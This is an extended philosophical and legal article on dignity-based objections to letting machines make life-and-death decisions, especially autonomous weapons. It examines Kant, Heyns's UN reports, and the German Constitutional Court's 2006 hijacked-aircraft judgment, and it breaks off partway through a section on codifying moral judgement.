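# Dignity-based objections to machines making life-and-death decisions

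## What the objection claims and the ideas it rests on

The dignity objection to machine decision-making is that letting a machine decide to kill or condemn someone wrongs that person, even if the decision is right. Lawyers, philosophers, churches and disarmament campaigners have pressed it mainly against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some also apply it to software that sentences defendants in criminal courts.

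Two imagined cases illustrate the objection. In the first, an autonomous weapon detects a soldier on a hillside, correctly classes him as a combatant (a member of the fighting forces, whom the enemy may lawfully attack) and kills him. He had not surrendered, he was not wounded, no civilian was near him, and a human gunner in the same place would also have fired. In the second, a court lets a computer program sentence a convicted robber, and the program gives him six years, the same term a careful judge would have chosen. According to the objection, both men have grounds for complaint about how the decision was made, even though neither has any about the result.

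In his 2017 article *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns assumes that an autonomous weapon hits a legitimate target. He then asks whether it matters, all else being equal, that an algorithm rather than a human being made the decision.

### Price, dignity and persons as ends

Much of the objection's vocabulary comes from Immanuel Kant, whose *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes things from persons. A thing has only relative worth. A hammer, for example, has worth only because somebody wants a nail driven in. Persons, by which Kant means rational beings, exist as ends in themselves, which is enough to limit what anyone may do to them.

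A few pages later (4:434–435 in the standard pagination), Kant puts the contrast in terms of price. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Useful things, such as skill at work, have a market price, and things that merely please, such as wit, have what Kant calls a fancy price. Something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. If a shell destroys a lorry, the army loses only the money it takes to buy another. If the shell kills the driver, someone else can do his job, but for Kant nobody is equivalent to the man himself. Philosophy Now's *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity* says that the passage alone explains little about why human beings should have such a worth. The reason, found in the surrounding argument, is that human beings have free will and can set their own ends.

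Kant turns the idea into a rule, the formula of humanity (4:429), which requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and "never merely as means". The word "merely" matters because the rule allows us to use people as means in some cases. A passenger who uses a taxi driver to get home does no wrong, because the driver has agreed to the arrangement and has her own purposes in it. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot share the borrower's end, because the borrower hides it from him.

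It is not obvious how this rule applies to the two cases. Kant did not think that dignity shields people from punishment. In a footnote, he rejects the Golden Rule as the basic moral principle, partly because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him. Defenders of the objection can agree, since they accept that a human judge may justly sentence the robber and a human soldier may lawfully shoot the man on the hill. But an army that shoots an enemy is removing him and does not seem to be using him for anything. So anyone who wants to derive a prohibition on autonomous weapons from the formula of humanity has to say more about what treating a person as an end requires of those who kill him.

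Philosophers also disagree about whether dignity is a value or a status. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, thinks it somewhat misleading to speak of the "value" of humanity and prefers to speak of its status. If dignity is a value, it can seem natural to add it up across people, and a machine that saves ten people by wronging one may then seem justified. A status is more naturally understood as a limit on what anyone may do to a person, regardless of the total.

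### Which sense of dignity

The same word has at least three other common meanings, and some of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

The first sense of dignity is rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English word acquired a stable use for the unearned worth of all persons only around 1830–1850. The idea may be much older. The encyclopedia also reports the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden's view that both senses go back to Rome, where Cicero wrote of the dignity of the human race. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has tried to join the two by treating modern human dignity as a high rank that societies now extend to everybody. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, recounts that a commentator named Pop noticed that the idea of rank would support a separate argument against autonomous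 weapons, that death at the hands of a lesser entity insults a person of standing. Pop added that opponents of the weapons do not actually make this argument.

Dignity can also mean autonomy, the capacity to direct one's life by one's own choices. Kant traced the worth of persons to this capacity, so worth and autonomy are closely related. But the loss of autonomy is a weak objection to machines in particular, because a bullet that kills a man ends all his choices whoever fires it, as Pop also observed. Heyns instead applies autonomy to the side that deploys the weapon. He argues that people who hand over life-and-death decisions lose a chance to make moral choices and answer for them, and that their own dignity suffers.

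Dignity can also mean composed bearing, the quality of someone who behaves honourably under pressure. Sharkey's example is Nelson Mandela. People have this kind of dignity to different degrees and can lose it. Whether the soldier on the hill dies calmly or in terror does not affect whether his enemies have wronged him.

The objection relies on dignity in the sense of inherent worth, which every person has simply as a person and which nobody can earn, lose or trade for a price. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 uses the word in roughly this sense. It is somewhat broader than Kant's sense, since he ascribed dignity to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, a qualification that modern writers rarely add. There is also no agreement on what this worth consists in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists as competing conceptions the special elevation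 of the human species, the potential that goes with rationality and the basic entitlements of each individual. Critics have concluded that the word is too vague to settle anything.

It is also unclear how a weapon could violate dignity if dignity is an inherent worth that nobody can lose. Bernhard Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, worries that if nothing in the physical world could affect this worth, the command not to violate it would be pointless. Sharkey discusses the standard example of concentration camp guards who degrade prisoners whose worth nevertheless remains whole, and she resolves the paradox by separating the inviolable kind of dignity from the kinds that people can lose. One can also say that the guards fail to show the prisoners the respect their worth requires, without reducing that worth. The objection is stronger when its defenders put it in terms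 of respect.

### The argument in numbered form

With dignity in this sense, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every person has dignity.
2. A decision to kill or condemn a person respects that person's dignity only if it meets some condition beyond being correct (the respect condition).
3. A machine's decision cannot meet the respect condition.
4. The resulting wrong is grave enough to forbid such decisions even where they would save lives.

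It follows that nobody should leave decisions to kill or condemn to machines, however accurate the machines become.

Most people in the debate accept the first premise, but Koch mentions thinkers who reject the idea of a uniquely human dignity because animals share so many of our capacities.

The second premise needs the most philosophical defense, because it denies that reaching the right answer is enough. The general idea is plausible, since a lynch mob that happens to hang the guilty man still wrongs him. But the mob is made up of humans, so the example shows that the manner of a decision can matter, not that a human must make it. Heyns offers a closer analogy in the mandatory death penalty. Many regard it as a violation of the right to life for a legislature to fix death in advance for every defendant who meets certain criteria, because a judge ought to consider the particular case. Someone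 who programs or activates an autonomous weapon likewise decides in the abstract who will die. The analogy is a good reason to demand individual consideration but a weaker reason to demand a human decision as such, since the legislators who enact a mandatory penalty are also human.

The third premise is that machines cannot meet the condition, and its defenders have to mean "cannot" literally. If machines merely fail to meet the condition today, the objection applies only until they do. Heyns thinks that machines "by their very nature" can never understand the importance of life, which is a much stronger claim than that current software does not understand it.

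Without the fourth premise, the other three establish only a pro tanto wrong, which counts against an act but which other reasons can outweigh. Heyns (2013) put the premise in its strongest form in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, writing that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide to kill, nothing else can justify deploying them, however competent they are. That makes the prohibition an absolute constraint, one that no good consequence can override. A reader could accept the first three premises and still reject this one.

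Writers differ most over what the respect condition is. These are the main candidates:

- Those who decide must not treat the person as a mere object, whether an obstacle to clear away or a set of data to process.
- Whoever decides must understand what a human life is worth or, in Koch's minimal version, must at least know that it is a human being who will die.
- Whoever decides must act for the right reasons, and not just produce the act that good reasons would have supported.
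- Killing must remain a relation between persons, an idea that Heyns takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel.
- The person must have some hope, however slim, of mercy from an enemy who is free to hold fire even when the law permits the shot.
- Somebody must deliberate about the particular case, which the philosopher Peter Asaro thinks the law of war already requires by implication.
- Somebody must take the death upon himself or herself as a moral cost.
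- A defendant must come before a judge who can hear the case and answer for the verdict.

In practice, some of these conditions can be met without the others. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone knows that there is a human being on the screen, which meets the condition about understanding, but the man below has hardly more chance of pleading with the pilot than with a computer. Sharkey cites a report for the Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, that sorts dignity arguments by whether they rest on duties of the one who kills or on rights of the one who dies. On that division, the demand for deliberation falls under duties and the hope of mercy under rights. Anyone who thinks the soldier on the hill is wronged should be able to say whether the weapon's users have breached a duty or a right.

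### Three objections that are not about dignity

Campaigners usually present the dignity objection together with others, so support for one can easily be mistaken for support for another. Sharkey divides the case against autonomous weapons into arguments about what the technology can do, arguments of principle (including dignity) and arguments about consequences such as the likelihood of war. She supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely only on dignity, partly because other weapons also violate it.

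The most familiar complaint is that the machines would break the laws of war. International humanitarian law requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. In the 2013 report, Heyns doubted that a robot could tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering, and he pointed out that lawyers explain the rule on excessive harm in terms such as common sense and good faith, which are hard to program. He also acknowledged that a frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only after it has come under fire, and that robots do not rape or take revenge. Better engineering could therefore answer this complaint. The rules it relies on mainly protect civilians, the wounded and those who surrender, whereas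 the dignity objection covers enemy fighters whom the law allows to be attacked.

The responsibility objection starts from the fact that a robot is not a moral agent, a being that can understand moral reasons, act on them and be answerable for what it does. If it commits what would otherwise be a war crime, courts must look for a human to hold responsible. Programmers and manufacturers each contribute only part of a complicated system. A commander is responsible for the crimes of subordinates if he knew or should have known what they were planning, but he may not understand the software well enough for that test to apply. Heyns listed possible remedies: assign responsibility in advance, record and review every lethal use, or split the liability. Adopting all of them might close the gap, but it would not answer the dignity objection, because in the case of the soldier on the hill there is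 no crime. The two objections overlap somewhat, since Heyns also feared a vacuum of *moral* responsibility, in which no human being takes on the burden of a death even when the killing is lawful. That worry belongs with the respect conditions.

Some critics also fear that such weapons make war more likely. People hold back from war because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill, and sending machines weakens these restraints. Heyns pointed out that even if each conflict killed fewer people, more frequent conflicts could raise the total. This is a prediction about populations, and evidence could in principle refute it. Remote-controlled drones raise the same fear, even though a human pilot makes every decision to fire. The fear also does not explain how being targeted by a machine would wrong an individual soldier.

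### How Heyns moved the question

The objection of principle predates Heyns. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned in 1976 against handing the work of judges to computers, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012. Heyns put the question before governments in a report dated 9 April 2013. He was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

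Much of the report deals with the laws of war, responsibility and the threshold for conflict. In nine paragraphs on taking human decision-making out of the loop, Heyns sets those worries aside and asks whether it would still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill and when, even if they could comply with the law and would save lives on average. In support of the view that it would be, he observes that most legal and moral codes assume that humans take the gravest decisions. Societies let machines do the work of a line umpire in sport but do not let them adjudicate in court, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. This is evidence that the conviction is widespread more than proof that it is right, and Heyns calls it a "belief" that a human being somewhere has to take the decision. He also leaves the question formally open. He recommended national moratoria on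 testing, producing and using the weapons, among other activities, until states agreed on a framework, and a panel of experts that would include philosophers as well as engineers and soldiers.

Heyns presented the report to the Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said, as quoted in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. According to the disarmament group Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), states had never before discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. UN Geneva's summary of the session (2013) records a mixed reception. Pakistan wanted a prohibition because it believed nobody could restrict such weapons once they existed. Mexico was troubled by the idea of robots with the power to decide arbitrarily on life and death. The European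 Union thought the subject belonged in arms control forums. The United States agreed that the Council lacked the expertise, and remarked that missiles capable of an autonomous mode had been in service for decades.

Heyns wrote about the value of life in 2013, but in his 2017 article he wrote about dignity. By then he had summarized the two halves of the debate as "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" He now flatly answered no to the second question for weapons without meaningful human control, which requires that a human understand, direct and be able to stop the use of force. For legal support he drew on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, protects dignity as an explicit right. He wanted the prohibition to hold even if fully autonomous weapons came to surpass human soldiers at targeting and could save many lives.

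## Being treated as an object

One version of the dignity objection interprets the respect condition as a rule that nobody may kill or condemn a person as though that person were a thing. Its defenders hold that an autonomous weapon breaks this rule whenever it kills a human being, even a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully shoot.

### Mousetraps, pests and data points

In *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), the roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn concede that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that to program a robot to kill is "to treat a rational being as if it were merely an object". They compare such a robot to a high-tech mousetrap and argue that we owe human beings better treatment than we give mice.

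Heyns used a similar image when he said that death by algorithm treats people like "pests or objects, as a nuisance that must be gotten rid of". Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, quotes both passages in a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). To explain why, Heyns draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in his 2017 article, arguing that human rights require others to take each person seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. A machine, he argues, kills whoever happens to be in its way, and one such death is indistinguishable from the next.

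But human soldiers already kill people as members of a category. Heyns himself explains that the law of war lets commanders target people by their status or conduct, without identifying them individually. If killing someone as one of many were an affront to dignity, most lawful killing in war would also be an affront.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer write that the victim of an autonomous weapon becomes "a data point in an automated killing machinery". Their reasons for stressing dignity are partly strategic. Campaigners had relied on the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since a similar argument had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. That argument could fail if the technology improves. It also implies that there is nothing wrong with machines that kill only soldiers, a view Rosert and Sauer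 reject.

Representing a person as data cannot be wrong in itself. A radiologist sees a patient as patches of grey and a drone pilot sees a man as a few pixels, but both know they are looking at a person. The objection to treating people as data gets its force from Rosert and Sauer's further point that the machinery has no conception of what it means to take a human life. This lack of understanding would be just as serious if the weapon used no data at all.

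The international lawyer Ozlem Ulgen offers a more explicitly Kantian reading. In *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020), she distinguishes dignity as a status, which brings rights and duties, from dignity as respectful treatment. She argues that autonomous weapons violate the status because their use denies the equality of persons. As Sharkey summarizes it, the side that uses them escapes physical danger while the danger to its targets grows. This objection to unequal risk applies equally to a drone with a human pilot. Ulgen's other objection, which is closer to Johnson and Axinn's, is that the weapons treat human beings as "disposable inanimate objects". In *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017), she also stresses that Kant's ethics cover wrongdoers, unlawful combatants and unjust enemies. They are covered because they have the capacity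 for rational conduct, which people keep even when they behave irrationally. So a soldier does not forfeit his dignity by fighting, even on the wrong side.

None of these writers makes it entirely clear who treats the victim as an object. A mousetrap has no attitude to mice, and a weapon that cannot recognize persons cannot despise them either. Any disrespect has to come from the people who build the weapon and switch it on. But a commander may deploy it reluctantly, after long thought about the men it will kill, while a human sniper may shoot the same men as if they were vermin.

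Defenders can answer that how we treat people does not depend only on how we feel about them. A slave owner who is fond of his slaves still treats them as property. Similarly, sending a machine to kill people might amount to treating them as things, whatever the commander feels. I think this is the most charitable reading of the mousetrap comparison, but defenders still have to explain why sending the machine would treat people as things.

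### Using a person and removing him

Kant's rule against treating humanity merely as a means, the most obvious basis for this objection, does not apply to an ordinary shot at an enemy soldier, because the army firing it is not using him. It would be just as well off if he had deserted that morning, whereas Kant's dishonest borrower needs a lender to get money. Armies do sometimes use enemy soldiers merely as means, for instance when they torture a captive for information or kill prisoners to frighten the rest, but they can do both without machines.

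Heyns in effect concedes this in his article, because he describes two ways of treating a human being as an object. A person can be given only instrumental value, as in slavery or rape, or no value at all, as in many massacres. Heyns must have the second in mind when he says that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed".

Kant's rule might cover that too, since it also requires us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end". Someone who walks past a drowning man does not use him, but hardly treats him as an end. This leaves open what it would take to treat an enemy soldier as an end while killing him.

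Kant's comment on the false promise suggests testing an act by whether the person it affects could share its purpose. If we apply this test to a single shot, it would forbid all killing in war, because a soldier cannot share the purpose of killing him, whether a human or a machine fires. If we apply it to the rules of war, it seems to permit autonomous weapons. A soldier could accept rules that allow each side to fire on the other's fighters, because the same rules allow him to fire back. An opponent of autonomous weapons would have to show that the soldier could accept a rule letting humans shoot at him but not one letting machines do so, and the formula of humanity gives no reason for that distinction. The soldier might even prefer the machine if it were better at detecting that he had surrendered.

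So the objection needs a separate idea of treating someone as a thing. Kant has one, though he does not develop it much. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that a court punishing a convict must never treat him merely as a means to other people's purposes, and must not place him among the objects of property law (6:331). The second requirement is closer to what Johnson and Axinn have in mind, because a person can be treated as a thing even when nobody has a use for him.

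One could say more precisely that an attacker treats a person as a thing when none of the features that distinguish persons from things affects what the attacker does. A crude weapon that fires at any warm shape fits this description, since it would fire at a man or a stove. A better weapon would hold fire if the man raised his hands to surrender, which a stove cannot do. By this standard, machines would treat people less like things as they improved, and the wrong would be a defect that engineers could repair.

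Defenders of the objection will reply that the weapon only matches a pattern, and that reacting to raised hands is different from recognizing a man who is surrendering. They may be right, but the objection is then about what a decision-maker has to understand rather than about objectification.

### Kant on the means of war

Ulgen writes that Kant restrains the methods and means of warfare both to preserve human dignity and to secure lasting peace between states. Kant's two most direct discussions of the matter support the peace rationale more clearly than the dignity rationale.

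In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argues that states should gradually abolish standing armies (8:345). He says that hiring men to kill and be killed seems to use them as mere machines and tools in the hands of the state, which is hard to reconcile with the right of humanity in our own person. He exempts citizens who voluntarily train from time to time to defend their country. Kant is objecting here to how a state treats its own soldiers, and he doesn't mention the enemies they shoot, so his argument differs from the dignity objection, although it sounds similar. If anything, it counts slightly in favour of autonomous weapons, because a state that has them no longer needs to use soldiers in this way.

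A page later (8:346), Kant forbids states at war to commit hostilities that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace. His examples include using assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, and inciting treason in the enemy state. Some trust in the enemy's way of thinking must remain even during war, or nobody could make peace and the fighting would end in extermination.

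*The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:347) bases the same limits on how the means of war affect those who use them. A state may defend itself by any means except those that would make its own subjects unfit to be citizens. Kant again rules out assassins and poisoners, along with spies and the spreading of false reports. He suggests that snipers who ambush individuals might belong with the assassins.

These rules would forbid some autonomous weapons. A machine that kept firing on troops who had surrendered under agreed terms would destroy the trust Kant wants to protect. A small drone that waited for a particular officer and killed him when he appeared looks a lot like the sniper in ambush. But an autonomous gun that fires openly on uniformed troops, and stops when they surrender, does not obviously break either rule. The sniper example also raises a problem for opponents of the weapons. He is a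 human who picks out one man and watches him closely before shooting, so Kant's objection to him cannot be that no human made the decision.

The remark about citizens is more promising. People who let machines kill on their behalf may become less fit to govern themselves, a concern close to Heyns's worry about the dignity of the side that deploys the weapons. But Kant's own examples of unfitness all involve treachery or underhand methods, so anyone making this argument would have to show that delegating the decision to kill corrupts people in a comparable way.

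### The hijacked aeroplane

Rosert and Sauer appeal to German law as well as to morality, citing Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which they say prohibits treating humans as objects. The article says only that human dignity is inviolable and that all state authority must respect and protect it. The prohibition comes from how the courts have interpreted the article, most relevantly in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). That case was about killing by the state, but no machine made any decision in it.

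The attacks of 11 September 2001 and a hijacking on 5 January 2003 led to the case. In the hijacking, an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre, and two fighter jets circled the plane. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He made his call, landed and let the police arrest him.

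The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 set out steps for such emergencies. The air force first had to monitor the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. It could then force the plane to divert or land, threaten force or fire warning shots. If all this failed, section 14(3) allowed the air force to shoot the plane down, but only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use the plane to kill people and that there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the cabinet, could give the order. Six people who often flew challenged the section, arguing that it let the state deliberately kill victims of a crime.

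The Court declared the section void on two grounds. The first concerned federal powers. The constitution allows the armed forces to help in disasters but not to use military weapons when they do so.

The second ground was the right to life, read together with human dignity. The Court relied on what German lawyers call the object formula, under which the state may not turn a person into a mere object of its action. Nor may it call people's status as subjects into question by failing to respect the worth that every human being has. On the Court's account, such treatment violates the person's claim to respect, not the dignity itself. The Court said that judges must consider the particular situation when applying the formula.

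The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape and have no influence over what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects. The Court reasoned that if the state then shoots the plane down, it also treats them as objects, because it kills them "as a means to save others" and decides on its own whether they will live.

The Court's phrase about means is imprecise, because the passengers' deaths do not help save anyone on the ground, and the rescue would go better if the plane were empty. The Court describes something closer to Heyns's second kind of objectification, in which the state acts as if the passengers' lives did not count. The judgment therefore supports the view that treating someone as an object can be wrong even when nobody is using that person.

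The Court rejected several arguments for the law. One was that people who board a plane accept the risk that the state will shoot it down, which the Court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers would die anyway. The judges answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, and that in practice nobody could be sure the passengers were doomed. They most harshly criticized the suggestion that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it openly described human beings as parts of a thing. They left open whether citizens might ever have to sacrifice themselves to save the state from destruction, because the Act dealt with accidents and crimes. The state also could not rely on its duty to protect the people on the ground, because it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

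The Court also considered uncertainty about the facts. A pilots' association told it that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft and that the hijackers' intentions remain speculative to the end. A cabin crew organization added that the situation on board can change within seconds. The Court found this convincing, but its main argument does not depend on it. It held that deliberately killing innocent people in such a hopeless position was inconceivable under the dignity clause, "especially" where such doubts exist.

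The Court saw no violation of dignity, however, in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. In its view, holding the attackers to the consequences of what they have freely chosen to do takes them seriously as subjects. They can also save themselves at any moment by giving up the attack, and if the suspicion is mistaken, those on board can show it by turning away or landing. The section was still void in its entirety because the federal government lacked the power to enact it.

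### Soldiers and bystanders

The judgment concerns the use of the armed forces "outside of a state of war", so it does not settle anything about battlefields, though one can still ask whether its reasoning holds there.

A soldier is more like the attackers than the passengers because he carries a weapon, is part of the threat, and can usually stop being a target by surrendering. By the Court's reasoning, killing him does not necessarily mean treating him as an object. This is a problem for Rosert and Sauer, who want the ban on objectification to protect both combatants and civilians.

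The resemblance is only partial, though. The Court stressed that the attackers had chosen their course and could call it off. A conscript may have had no choice about fighting, and the law of war allows the enemy to shoot him in his sleep, when he can neither fight nor surrender. Someone could argue on these grounds that killing him does treat him as an object, but the argument would apply whether a rifleman or a machine fired, because it depends on the soldier's situation. The judgment gives a reason to require that autonomous weapons recognize surrender, so that the soldier's own choices still count, but no reason to think that a weapon that met this requirement would objectify him.

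Civilians have a stronger claim than soldiers. Like the passengers, they have done nothing to bring the attack on themselves and often cannot get away. Heyns thinks incidental casualties are even more clearly reduced to objects than the targets are. Sharkey reports that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic of dignity arguments against these weapons, also considers civilians first. His reason is that soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though again this is less true of conscripts.

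Even so, he denies that being killed by an autonomous weapon is demeaning in itself. He thinks the threat to dignity comes partly from dread. Usually only one side has the weapons, people cannot predict or understand what they will do, and the weapons may fail to tell civilians from fighters. Living under them could cause mental pain severe enough to violate dignity as torture does. Sharkey observes that remote-controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread.

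The German judgment is less helpful to civilians in war than it first appears. The Court considered bystanders who might be hit by wreckage if the state shot down a plane carrying only attackers. It said that the state must protect their lives too and must take them into account before giving the order. But it dealt with them under proportionality, when weighing the harm against the lives saved, and did not say that the risk turned them into objects. Most civilians who die near a military target are more like these bystanders than like passengers in a plane that is shot down.

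Under the 2005 Act, a cabinet minister would have made the decision, perhaps in anguish, but the law was still struck down. The passengers' complaint was that they would be killed to save others when they were innocent and helpless, and having a human decide did not resolve that complaint. Extending the same protection to civilians in war would also forbid human gunners to fire when they know that bystanders will die, and so would prohibit much of what the law of war now permits. Anyone who accepts those deaths when a gunner causes them needs a further reason to object when a machine does.

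## Understanding the value of a life and acting for the right reasons

Many opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a decision to kill respects the victim only if whoever makes it understands what the victim stands to lose. Even a gunner who fires knowing that bystanders will die knows what dying is, and these opponents think this is the important difference between the gunner and a machine. Some add that the decision-maker must also act for the right reasons.

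### Knowing what a death is

Human Rights Watch has argued for more than a decade that decisions to kill require this kind of understanding. Sharkey quotes a 2014 report in which Bonnie Docherty wrote that inanimate machines cannot comprehend the significance of losing a life, and that letting them decide when to take one would degrade human dignity. Her colleague Steve Goose repeated the point in 2017. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, argues that whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it as well as its consequences. On this view, even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would violate dignity, because nothing in the process would understand what a life is worth.

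Understanding the value of a life has to mean more than having information about it, because a weapon's software could contain the facts that death is permanent and that soldiers have families, and could give those facts some weight. Human Rights Watch cites the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that people know the value of life from their own experience of being mortal and losing others. It also cites Sharkey's view that robots cannot empathize with others' pain because they have no living bodies and feel no pain themselves.

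The philosopher Maciej Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, objects that hardly any soldier would pass this test. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of those who have fought well in a just cause were in such a complex state of mind when they fired, and nobody could have checked. We do not usually say that a soldier who feels nothing as he shoots wrongs an enemy he lawfully kills. In Zając's view, the enemy has a right to be treated in a certain way, but not to be thought of in a certain way. The law of war already prohibits killing him or making him suffer needlessly, and protects him once he surrenders.

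Human Rights Watch could reply that it asks only for the capacity to understand what a death is, whatever the person feels at the time. A gunner who is thinking only about the range still has that understanding. But if it has no effect on the shot, it is hard to see how it benefits the man who dies. If it makes the gunner look twice or hold his fire, the person targeted gains a more careful decision or a chance of mercy, and those would be worth having whether or not understanding matters in itself.

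Soldiers' indifference can also count against autonomous weapons. *Crimes of dispassion*, a paper on systematic killing, argues that dehumanization affects those who kill as well as those who die, and that official authorization and routine make it worse. It argues that autonomous weapons amplify dehumanization, authorization and routine, and so weaken moral restraint. If so, a soldier who feels nothing is a warning about where war is heading and a poor standard for judging machines. But this argument concerns the weapons' effect on the side that uses them, and it does not show that a single careful use wrongs the person killed.

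### Judgement in the law of war

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that existing law already requires human judgement. He is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed translating the law of war into programmed constraints, with an "ethical governor" that would block any attack the rules prohibit. Arkin thought such machines might obey the law better than soldiers do, partly because they could be sacrificed in situations where nobody would expect a human to give up their life.

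Asaro replies that the law is much less like a program than this implies. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants, but a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection, and deciding who has done so takes interpretation. Under the Red Cross guidance, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must have designed it to support one side against the other. A man firing from his doorway may be joining the battle or defending his family from looters, and only the first would make him a lawful target. The rule on excessive harm is even harder to apply, because a commander must weigh lives against a military objective when neither has a fixed value.

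These arguments don't prove that a machine would get the answers wrong. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to decide at all. He argues that the law gives fighters a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, which is different from a duty to reach a particular result. A commander can pass this duty only to another responsible human, whom he must supervise. Asaro concludes that no level of accuracy would entitle a machine to decide. If software could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, armies should use it to advise soldiers.

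His standard is demanding for humans too. He wants an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". He says an untrained operator who has seconds to approve each name on a list of targets is perhaps no better than an automaton.

Soldiers under fire often have no time to deliberate, so one could object that Asaro's standard would make ordinary combat wrong. He answers that the allowances we make for people under stress should not become our ideal. That is fair, but if soldiers can regularly fall short of an ideal without wronging anyone, it does not seem to be something each enemy can claim as a right.

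Another weakness of the legal argument is that the Geneva Conventions presuppose human judgement because all soldiers were human when states agreed them in 1949. We cannot infer from this whether those states would have refused a machine that applied the rules equally well. MacIntosh (2017) thinks deploying a robot is ethically much the same as sending out soldiers, whom commanders do not directly control and who vary in moral discernment, provided that the robot's users take account of what it cannot do. Asaro would answer that even a soldier with poor discernment, unlike a robot, can bear a duty, so the two disagree about responsibility as much as about understanding.

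### Arbitrary killing

Asaro also argues that a killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control. Sharkey reports that Heyns likewise thought targeting decisions become arbitrary when no human deliberates. Arbitrariness matters legally because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties, forbids states to take life arbitrarily.

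Zając thinks it is contradictory to call a process arbitrary if it reliably complies with the law. If a weapon's choices consistently match what human experts in the law of war would recommend, the weapon must be responding to the facts that the law makes relevant, such as whether a man is fighting or has surrendered. A coin toss is arbitrary because its result doesn't depend on any such facts. So people who say that the weapon kills arbitrarily must expect it to break the law, which is a complaint about its performance.

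A lot depends on the word "consistently", because a weapon that recognized soldiers by the cut of their jackets might match the experts in every trial and then fail in a town where farmers wore army surplus. Zając could say that such a weapon was never reliable. He also considers a machine that breaks the law less often than soldiers do but commits worse violations when it fails, such as shooting a toddler, which a well-trained soldier might never do on purpose. He would not allow such a machine, but he thinks the ordinary law of war is enough to exclude it.

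Asaro's remarks about excessive harm suggest a better reply. If human judgement partly determines how many lives a military gain is worth, there may be no independent fact for a machine to detect, and it can only imitate past verdicts. Yet imitation seems good enough where experts agree. Where they disagree, an officer has no independent fact to detect either but, unlike the machine, can explain the verdict and answer for it.

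Lawyers also use "arbitrary" more broadly than Zając does. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, includes injustice, unpredictability and a lack of due process in its definition, so even an accurate machine could act arbitrarily if it denied people a procedure they were entitled to. This is a serious worry about courts, but it is less clear what procedure a soldier could claim on a battlefield, where a human gunner would not give him a hearing either. Human Rights Watch accepts that in armed conflict the rules on distinguishing combatants and on excessive harm can determine which killings are arbitrary. If a weapon obeyed those rules, Zając's argument would largely succeed.

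### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser look for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove and that would not apply equally to driverless cars. They offer two, and John Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs the first as follows.

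1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues focus mainly on the second premise. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even philosophers who favour principles often admit that recognising when a principle applies takes judgement. A soldier following a rule against excessive force, for example, must still judge what counts as excessive.

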